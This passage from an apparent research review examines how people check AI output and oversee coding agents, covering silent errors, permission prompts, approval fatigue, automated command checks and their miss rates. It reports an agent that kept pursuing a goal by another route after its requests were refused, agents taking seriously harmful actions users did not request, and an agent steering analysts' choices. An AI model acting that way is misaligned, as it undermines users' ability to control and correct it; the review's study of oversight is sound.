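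Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not resolve (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was barely higher when they had resolved the error, at 4.30 compared with 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 compared with 3.94 in the second. Seeing their results between the rounds did not measurably improve how well their confidence matched their success.

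Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved errors and 3.49 for missed ones. The sixteen people who resolved one silent error and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But the ratings were useful only for comparing a person's own tasks, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not spend more time or run more checks than others.

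Few of the failures came from not checking at all. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Silent errors |
|---|---|
| All attempts | 71 |
| Did something beyond running the supplied tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved the other two errors without a check aimed at a specific risk. The largest drop is between the second and third rows. In 23 cases, people made only a generic check, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its work. In another five, they had the evidence but did not understand what it meant. In the formula, d was only about 40% for people who did more than the minimum, mainly because they did not work out what could be wrong.

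Professionals show a similar habit. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* describes a study by Gu and colleagues, who watched 22 data analysts verify AI-generated analyses. The analysts first checked what the tool had done, and didn't examine whether the result made sense until something looked wrong. If an error has no visible signs, analysts who work this way may never examine the result.

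Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. In successful attempts, participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

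The share of silent errors that participants resolved rose with their programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents showed no such association. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill.

Participants also resolved more silent errors in the second round (51%) than in the first (28%). They attempted extra checks about as often in both rounds, but were much more likely to recognise the error in the second. They may have improved through practice, or because they learned from the first round's results that working code might still be wrong.

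A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between. This fits the cost-benefit account if a failure raises people's estimate of p and a success lowers it again. But the estimate would have to drop a lot after one success, and Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju found that people adjust such estimates only about half as far as they should.

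The 9% comes from six people, and one more success would have doubled it. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The contrast remained statistically significant after correcting for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive rather than conclusive. Over the whole experiment, participants resolved about 39% of silent errors before seeing a visible failure and 40% afterwards.

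Every participant used the same agent, so the study cannot show whether people check less as automation increases. Its tasks were short exercises with planted errors, and one participant said the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve much effort. The same people might check more carefully at work, where the stakes are higher. But they may also have checked more than usual because they were in a study and had a warning about the tests, and few jobs provide such reminders.

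### Checking facts and sources

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges from real conversations in which a user replied to an answer containing a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visibly questioning it.

This figure includes users who only asked the assistant whether it was sure. It leaves out users who opened a source or searched the web without telling the assistant, because the records don't contain those actions. The true rate of verification could therefore be higher or lower. Users also questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Conversations about technical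 problems were more likely to be in this group than conversations about writing.

Users often had no source to open. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals was right about two thirds of the time, which would lower the 32% to about 21%, still about 16 times the share with a web address. The records may also lack some links that users saw. Even so, an answer that mentions an official report without linking to it may lower a reader's estimate of p without making the claim easier to check.

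A citation can increase trust even among readers who don't open it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, either because they found irrelevant sources or because distrustful people check more.

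In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised by Blanchard and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when sources accompanied them. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. The finding by Ding and colleagues doesn't contradict this, since they measured trust rather than reliance and some of their citations were unrelated to the answer.

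Showing people how uncertain a model is can lead them to check its answers less. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, another saw this for each reasoning step, and a third saw it for each word. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. People who saw uncertainty for each step did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided. They did not agree with the model more often, but they seem to have used its uncertainty estimates in place of outside evidence. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

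The most direct evidence on how people check finished work comes from Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, an analysis of conversations with its assistant, Claude. When Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or program, users put more effort into their instructions. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context.

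These differences are consistent with more automation leading to less checking, but Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* notes that they are correlations. People ask for artifacts and for conversation in different situations, and someone who receives a program may test it by running it without mentioning this in the conversation. To isolate the effect of a finished product, researchers would have to give people the same claims, with the same mistakes, in a conversation and in a completed document, and record what they check outside the chat.

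## Approving an agent's actions

An agent that needs approval shows the user what it is about to do and continues only if the user allows it. The user therefore reviews the action before it happens, whereas a user who checks a finished document does so after the assistant has done the work. If version E had to ask before sending a reply, the worker could stop the $92 refund before the customer saw it, and the shop would lose nothing.

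But the worker has to judge each action separately, often with little information. She might notice the mistake in a prompt that reads "Refund $92 for one broken lamp?", but not in one that reads "Allow the assistant to issue a refund?" Real prompts are often more like the second. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, prompts show the command an agent wants to run but not its effect on the files. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

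Refusing an action doesn't necessarily stop an agent from pursuing the same goal. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee refused several requests from an agent during debugging. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had set.

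### From approving every step to approving none

Most of the evidence on approval comes from programming, where agents run commands that can delete files or change live systems. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six settings for Claude Code, the company's coding agent:

| Setting | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project folder |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands, such as moving or copying |
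| Plan | Read files and explore the project before changing it |
| Auto | Everything, unless an automated check blocks it |
| Don't ask | Read files and use tools the user approved in advance, but nothing else |
| Bypass | Almost everything, with no check |

A setting can reduce prompts without giving the agent more autonomy. For example, the "don't ask" setting never prompts the user, but it allows the agent to do very little. Under "auto", a second language model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row the user has to approve actions manually again. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a similar check, reports that the check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats lead to an interruption.

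Many users had stopped approving every step before automated checks became standard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off approval prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated checks the default for most individual and team plans.

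A common explanation is approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who click "approve" many times eventually stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this because, like an agreement rate, it depends on how many of the proposed actions are bad. If 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are dangerous and the user wants the rest, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. The figure also leaves out every command that users have told the agent not to ask about.

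A more direct test used 1,053 testers whom a research vendor had hired for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

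The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Having a person review prompts as these testers did would therefore improve the automated check very little.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the failure, since testers failed to stop about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. People who click quickly may reach 50 prompts more often, so the later group may have been less careful from the start.

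Anthropic published these results to defend a product decision, and its testers had little reason to protect code that wasn't theirs. A developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. The 89% is also incomplete without a false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked every command would score 100%. In an earlier evaluation Anthropic published in March, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

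Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, even though people stopped few dangerous commands in a test. The advice makes sense if people read a few important requests more carefully than a long series of routine ones.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the difference could partly reflect who they were or what they were working on.

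Practitioners' reports of their own behavior are more encouraging. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. About three quarters said they paid closer attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. Either practitioners are much more careful than the paid testers were, or they overestimate their own care. Nobody observed the respondents at work, so it is unclear from the survey which is true.

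People did much better in an experiment with simpler requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the task and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the extra actions and about 6% of the necessary ones.

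Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. By the study's standard, participants should have refused more than a third of them, whereas each paid tester saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. The session was also short. But the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since an extra action may be welcome. For example, 88% of these participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would consider dangerous.

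People's sense of control did not reliably reflect how well they were protected. In Yan's study, the participants who set standing rules in advance blocked only about 40% of the extra actions, mostly because they chose to have the agent ask them first and then approved its requests. Yet they reported feeling about as much in control as the others.

### Why users reject more plans than prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic concludes that they scrutinise plans more. They may well do so, but a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any single decision, whether it appears in a prompt or a plan. If a plan contains 16 such decisions and the objections are independent, the chance of at least one is

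1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

A user could therefore be equally careful about every decision and still reject plans 13 times as often as prompts.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, ranks abstract plans and previews of file changes as the most informative displays. Prompts that show one command on a single line are among the least informative, and are the most common in commercial products.

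Users may reject a plan without having found an error in it. In the customer-service office, a worker might reject a plan to offer a refund because she would rather send a new lamp, although either would satisfy the customer. Changing course is also easy before the work has begun. In a study by He and colleagues, people who couldn't edit plans trusted flawed ones about as often as correct ones, so a high rejection rate may reflect strong preferences rather than an ability to notice mistakes.

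### Approving less and interrupting more

Users can also supervise an agent by watching it work and interrupting when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

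One reading is that experienced users become complacent and stop checking an agent's actions because they have seen many harmless ones. Some practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described this, including one who stopped caring about permissions because the requests were all similar. In the survey, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

Anthropic favours another reading, in which users replace step-by-step approval with monitoring. Users who approve each action seldom need to interrupt the agent, while those who let it run must step in when it goes wrong. Complacency alone would not predict more interruptions. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, also found that the 17 developers they interviewed supervised agents in several ways, by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and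 reviewing the results.

Both readings can be true, even of the same person. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupted or redirected agents, and 40.2% said they let agents run with little monitoring. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 9% of respondents did both. A developer might watch an agent closely while it changes a payment system but hardly monitor it while it writes tests.

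Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for its figures. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users may approve every step only because they haven't changed the default. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from other users to begin with, so the curve may not show how an individual user changes.

Users' reasons for interrupting somewhat weaken the case that they are monitoring the agent. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% holds at every level of experience, interruptions that add context or correct the agent rise with experience from about 1.6 to 2.9 per 100 turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development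 but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That would be alarming if many of those turns needed correcting, but half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and most may be fine. Without knowing how many turns went wrong, nobody can tell from the interruption rate whether users are vigilant.

Monitoring also works better for slow mistakes than for sudden ones. A user watching an agent rewrite the wrong part of a program has minutes to notice, but an agent may delete a database before the user has read the command. Users who switch from approving actions to monitoring them can still redirect the work, but they depend on backups, restricted access or an automated check to protect against sudden, irreversible actions.

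The amount of output also limits supervision. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. People therefore have to choose what to check, and the value of monitoring depends on whether they choose the right parts. The rise in interruptions is reasonable evidence that experienced users still supervise their agents, but it doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous action. Researchers could test this by planting one in a long session and recording who stops it in time.

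### Who decides what to do and how to do it

A user can give up control of individual commands and still decide what the agent should achieve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the important decisions and credited each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished. They made only about 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

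This division makes the low rejection rate for permission prompts less surprising, because the prompts mostly concern execution, which users have largely handed over to the agent. A developer who cares whether a program calculates refunds correctly may have no opinion about which command the agent uses to search the files.

The 70% may overstate how much users decide for themselves, because an agent can steer users towards the plan they settle on. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work with an agent that argued for one of two defensible options, chosen at random, at each of four decisions. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

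Anthropic also had the model rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. In a typical novice session, one prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output. In a typical expert session, it set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts therefore delegated more work with each instruction, and their sessions succeeded more often:

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
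| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

The adjusted rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, so the difference is unlikely to be entirely due to experts choosing easier tasks. But the model inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user, so a user could look like a novice because the session went badly. Anthropic did not know whether anyone later used the code or found faults in it.

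Verified success also required evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's own confirmation. All three can be present despite a silent error, as happened with many of the confident programmers Dissanayake and colleagues observed. The results are therefore better evidence that experts get agents to finish tasks than that experts catch the agents' mistakes.

### Whether heavy delegation is over-reliance

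The number of actions per prompt doesn't show whether a user over-relies on an agent. An expert who specifies exactly how a program should handle refunds can let an agent take 12 steps without giving up any decision she cares about. A novice who writes "fix the refunds" and accepts the agent's interpretation has delegated more judgement, even if the agent takes only five steps.

Delegating most of the planning is more worrying. In sessions where the agent made over 80% of planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, twice as many as when users kept over 80% of the execution decisions. Users who hand over the plan have less to judge the result against. Even so, they aren't over-relying on the agent if the task is unimportant or they have another way to find out whether it succeeded.

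Whether permission prompts are worth reading depends on how long reading takes and how much harm it prevents, as with checking finished work. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and careful reading takes 10 seconds per prompt and catches half of the dangerous ones. Reading all 1,000 takes about 2.8 hours and prevents half an accident on average, so it is worthwhile if an accident would be worse than losing about 5.6 hours of work. If an automated check has already stopped 89% of the dangerous commands and the reader catches half of the rest, an accident would have to be worse than losing about 50 hours of work.

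On these assumptions, a developer who approves prompts without reading them may be acting sensibly in an isolated copy of a project, where the worst outcome is an hour spent restoring files. The same habit on a live customer database would be over-reliance, even if nothing went wrong. Practitioners seem to recognise the difference, since 82.2% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But deadlines can override this judgement. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver a piece of work described shipping the generated code without reading any of it, once it seemed to run.

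## Mental workload and engagement

Mental workload is the effort a task demands, and engagement is the attention, thought and action a person puts into it. They often rise together because hard tasks force people to concentrate, but with an assistant they can vary separately. A worker's workload can be low whether or not she checks version D's drafts, and it can be high while she neglects something important. For example, she may have to reword her request six times to get an acceptable apology, and then forget to check the refund.

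To tell whether an assistant is helping efficiently, a manager needs both a workload score and a measure of engagement, such as how often the worker opens the order.

### Less attention for the same workload

Research on cars shows that mental workload and engagement can change separately. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies covering 1,482 people. The studies compared manual driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over.

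| Outcome | Difference with automation on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 higher | 0.29 to 0.73 higher |
| Doing other things, such as using a phone | 0.28 higher | 0.05 to 0.51 higher |

The differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Workload hardly changed, but drivers watched the road less. The evidence on other activities is weaker because it came mostly from three simulator samples, and the studies on real roads found no reliable difference.

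The workload average also combines measures that gave different results. Drivers rated their workload somewhat lower with automation, though this could be chance. Physiological measures such as heart rate and pupil size showed no difference. Reaction tests suggested slightly higher workload with automation. In these tests, the driver responds to a light, sound or vibration every few seconds, and researchers usually take a slow response to mean that driving leaves little attention to spare. But Vasta and Biondi point out that drivers may also respond slowly when their workload is too low, so a slow response could instead mean that the driver's mind has wandered.

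Self-rated workload fell clearly (by 0.58) in studies that gave drivers a second task in both modes, but not in studies where they only had to drive. Automation may therefore make work feel easier mainly for people who have something else to do. For example, version E might make the day easier for a worker who answers the phone while it handles complaints, but perhaps not for one whose only job is to watch it.

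Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away because supervising is dull and they want to bring their workload back to a comfortable level. If so, people won't necessarily use the effort that automation frees up to supervise it. The older experiments on degrees of automation also gave mixed results for workload.

### From producing to judging

Automation may also fail to reduce workload because it replaces one kind of work with another. A worker who answers a complaint without help looks up the order, works out the refund and writes the letter. With version D, she describes what she wants, reads the draft, decides whether it is right and fixes it. Reading is quicker than typing, but she also has to work out why the draft promises what it does, which she would already know if she had written it.

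Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, looked for this change in ordinary jobs. They surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks. For each example, respondents rated whether six kinds of thinking took more or less effort than they would have without AI:

| Kind of thinking | Less effort | More effort |
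|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 4% |
| Understanding and organising ideas | 79% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 5% |
| Judging quality | 55% | 16% |

Every kind of thinking usually became easier, but judging quality was at least three times as likely as any other kind to become harder. Respondents' comments help explain this. They spent less time gathering information and more time verifying it. One lawyer said the AI tended to make up information that supported his argument, so he had to check it by hand. They also spent less time solving problems and more time fitting the AI's solution into their own work. For one respondent, adapting generated code took more effort than writing it would have. Finally, they did less of the task themselves and more of what Lee and colleagues call stewardship,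 which means steering the AI while remaining accountable for the result.

Respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. Each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, halved the odds that they reported critical thinking (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50), which would lower a 59% chance to about 42%. Each additional point of confidence in their own ability raised the odds by about 30%.

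These associations don't show that confidence in AI makes people think less. Someone with an easy task has good reason both to trust the AI and to give the result little thought, and 55 respondents said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial. The survey also relied on people's memory of their own thinking. Before answering, respondents read examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email, which may have led them to report more checking.

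The effort ratings are ambiguous too. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that "less effort" could mean that people thought just as much with better support, handed the thinking to the AI, or thought less. Some respondents also seem to have confused the effort of doing the task with the effort of thinking critically about it. The survey is therefore better evidence that the work changes than that people think less overall. Six of its seven authors worked at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, although the warnings about over-reliance don't make its products look good.

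### Sentences, paragraphs or no help

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving the same people different amounts of help. *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues, 2024) compared unaided writing with the equivalents of versions B and C. It used GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. The 131 participants, recruited through the health system of a large American university, included administrative staff and patients as well as healthcare workers.

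Each participant wrote three argumentative responses of at least 250 words, on different topics: one without help, one with sentence suggestions and one with paragraph suggestions. They worked on a video call and shared their screens so the researchers could see that nobody used another AI tool. In the two assisted conditions, writers could press the Tab key to see up to five suggestions, which they could accept, change or dismiss. Two people rated the quality of each text.

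| Outcome, compared with no help | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | −334 | −795 |
| Quality (1 to 7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Writing speed | No significant change | Nearly a fifth faster |
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | −0.22, not significant | −0.66, not significant |
| Satisfaction with the text (1 to 20) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Feeling of ownership (1 to 20) | −3.66 | −5.65 |

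Paragraph suggestions produced better texts in less time, while sentence suggestions produced worse texts than no help. Paragraph suggestions most helped people who did not write regularly, improving their texts by 0.53 points. Professional writers showed no measurable benefit, but the experiment included only about seven of them.

The drop in edits mostly reflects less typing. Without help, participants made roughly 2,400 edits to produce a text of about 250 words, so most edits were probably single keystrokes. A writer who accepts a paragraph from the assistant avoids hundreds of keystrokes, however carefully she reads it first. Edit counts therefore can't be used to tell whether participants thought less about the argument.

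The workload result is also less informative than it may seem. With paragraph suggestions, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 0.3, so the experiment could have missed a modest saving. Dhillon and colleagues also averaged the six ratings of the NASA Task Load Index, and such an average can stay the same while the experience changes. Here is an invented example on the questionnaire's usual scale from 0 to 100, where a high performance score means that the person felt unsuccessful:

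| Rating | Writing alone | Using suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 40 |
| Performance | 30 | 40 |
| Effort | 60 | 40 |
| Frustration | 30 | 70 |
| Average | 40 | 40 |

This person finds the work less demanding and much more annoying, but her average doesn't move. Reporting the six ratings separately would reveal this.

Satisfaction fell even when quality rose. Dhillon and colleagues suggest this is because people value a text partly for the effort they put into it. Effort may also explain the ratings of ownership, which were about 19 out of 20 without help and fell most with paragraph suggestions. But the ownership question reminded participants that they had collaborated with an AI, which may have lowered their ratings. Participants had also written less of the text themselves, so the lower ratings may have been accurate.

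### Why short suggestions might be worse than none

Dhillon and colleagues attribute the poor results of sentence suggestions to interruption. A writer has to stop composing, judge a suggested sentence that isn't part of a wider plan, and then return to her own line of thought. A suggested paragraph also interrupts her, but it offers a structure she can build on.

A calculation shows how the length of a suggestion could matter. Suppose a worker needs 10 seconds to find her place again after each request for a suggestion, reads four words per second, and accepts half of the suggestions. Each accepted word saves her one second of writing.

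- A sentence of 16 words costs 10 + 4 = 14 seconds and saves an average of 8, so she loses 6 seconds.
- A paragraph of 80 words costs 10 + 20 = 30 seconds and saves an average of 40, so she gains 10 seconds.

The model is equally good in both cases, but in the second the user gets more words for each interruption. An assistant can therefore become more useful by doing more per interruption, even if its suggestions don't improve.

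The experiment supports this account only in part. If interruptions mainly wasted time, sentence suggestions should have slowed people down, but their writing speed did not measurably change. Their texts got worse, so if interruptions were the cause, they must have disrupted the argument without taking much time. Self-rated workload did not rise either, although constant switching should be tiring.

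Participants also chose when to interrupt themselves, because suggestions appeared only when they pressed Tab. An assistant that displays sentences unasked might be more disruptive. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study Implications of Google Smart Compose* describes a test of even shorter suggestions, in which 119 people had 25 minutes to write about whether hard work or luck matters more for success. One group saw Google's suggestions for the next few words as they typed, much like version A, and the other did not, but their texts did not differ noticeably in length, structure or complexity. Writers took longer to accept a suggestion than to edit or reject one, which researcher Robert Cummings interprets as care over their own wording. The experiment did not compare the quality of the arguments, so it doesn't rule out the kind of damage that Dhillon and colleagues found.

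Practice could also account for some of the gap between paragraph and sentence suggestions. Dhillon and colleagues used three orders, in which paragraph suggestions either came first or immediately followed sentence suggestions. As a result, 78 of the 131 participants had just practised with the tool when they received paragraphs, while only 53 had used it before they received sentences. However, practice doesn't obviously explain why sentences did worse than no help.

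Dhillon and colleagues did not test the interruption account directly. A study could do so by offering writers the same paragraph either all at once or one sentence at a time. If writers produced worse texts when they received it one sentence at a time, the cause would be the interruptions and not the content of the suggestions.

### A copilot compared with an agent

People can hand a coding agent much more than a paragraph between interruptions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the share of correct solutions rose from 25% with Copilot to 60% with the agent OpenHands, or seven more of the 20 students. Only students using the agent solved the two data-analysis problems.

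Students who reached a correct solution spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with the agent. These averages come from only five students with Copilot and twelve with the agent. Chen and colleagues counted all the time from start to finish for Copilot, but for the agent they counted only the periods between it stopping and resuming work on a new message. With the agent's working time included, the average was 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore reduced the students' share of the work but did not finish the job any sooner.

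The value of this saving depends on what people do while they wait. A programmer with a second task can work on it, but has to switch back and forth. The students had no second task, and one described "just kind of sitting there". Supervising left them, like the drivers, with spare attention and nothing in particular to do with it.

Students also reported a lower mental workload with the agent. On average, they rated their agreement with a statement saying so at 3.95 out of 5, a statistically significant difference from the neutral score of 3. One student compared the experience to autopilot. But the rating comes from a single question comparing the two tools after the students had used both, so it doesn't show which part of the work became easier.

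The students' messages and recordings show more clearly how they spent their time. With Copilot, they installed software and ran the code themselves, and one spent about eight minutes getting the software to work. The agent did most of this on its own, and students spent their time inspecting its work, asking it to explain changes and telling it what to fix. One asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. An earlier study found that programmers spent 22.4% of their time verifying suggestions from autocomplete tools. Chen and colleagues suspect that the burden of verification is greater with agents, but they could not separate the time students spent reading from the time they spent writing instructions.

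More students understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. The average was 2.45 on the five-point scale, where a low score favoured Copilot, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). One student said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. A plausible drawback of automation is that when an agent fixes its own mistakes, programmers avoid fixing them but learn less about how the code works.

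The rise in correct solutions suggests that the workload fell mostly because the agent helped efficiently. If students had merely stopped paying attention, the agent would have had to make up for it, and Chen and colleagues had deliberately chosen problems that agents had failed to solve alone. But students can reach a correct solution without understanding it, and that might matter only later, when someone has to change the code. Students were no more satisfied with the agent, and on balance they preferred to keep using Copilot.

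Three of the study's four authors were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company that makes OpenHands. This is a reason for some caution about how they measured effort, since leaving out the agent's running time favours their product. However, they do report the total time and the less favourable results on satisfaction and understanding.

### Brain activity during essay writing

All these studies infer engagement from behaviour or self-reports. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, tried to measure it more directly with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Over four months, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions, a third of them with ChatGPT, a third with a search engine, and a third without tools.

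Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, meaning how closely the signals at different electrodes were related. It was strongest in people who used no tools, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group also had trouble quoting from their own essays and felt the least ownership of them. In a fourth session, 18 participants changed conditions. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without tools and showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpret as under-engagement.

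"Cognitive debt" is a term for the possible long-term harm of using AI. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that some researchers use it for a decline in an individual's engagement and skill, and others for a software team's loss of shared understanding of its code.

The most detailed criticism comes from *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026). One of its objections is that the sample was too small. By its calculation, a study of this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers would accept an 80% chance, but the fourth session, with 18 people in two groups, is small even by that standard.

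The number of comparisons makes this worse. The EEG analysis involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and that many tests at the usual threshold would produce about 50 significant results by chance even if there were no real differences. Kosmyna and colleagues applied a correction for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not establish exactly how or where. They also found contradictions in the reporting, including one between the results and the discussion about which group quoted its essays more accurately in the fourth session.

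The differences between groups were also less consistent than the summary suggests. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without tools, and in some others it had stronger connectivity than the search-engine group. A connection counted as "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't show that a group's brains were inactive.

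Even a clear difference in connectivity would be hard to interpret. Kosmyna and colleagues describe the EEG as a measure of cognitive load but also treat weak connectivity as a sign of low engagement. If one signal is used to measure both, it can't show whether ChatGPT made the essay easier to write or made people care less about it. The difference could also arise because reading and selecting text uses the brain differently from composing it. Stanković and colleagues add that the study hardly examines emotional involvement and persistence, though its own definition of engagement includes them, and that an assistant might increase both by making writing less frustrating.

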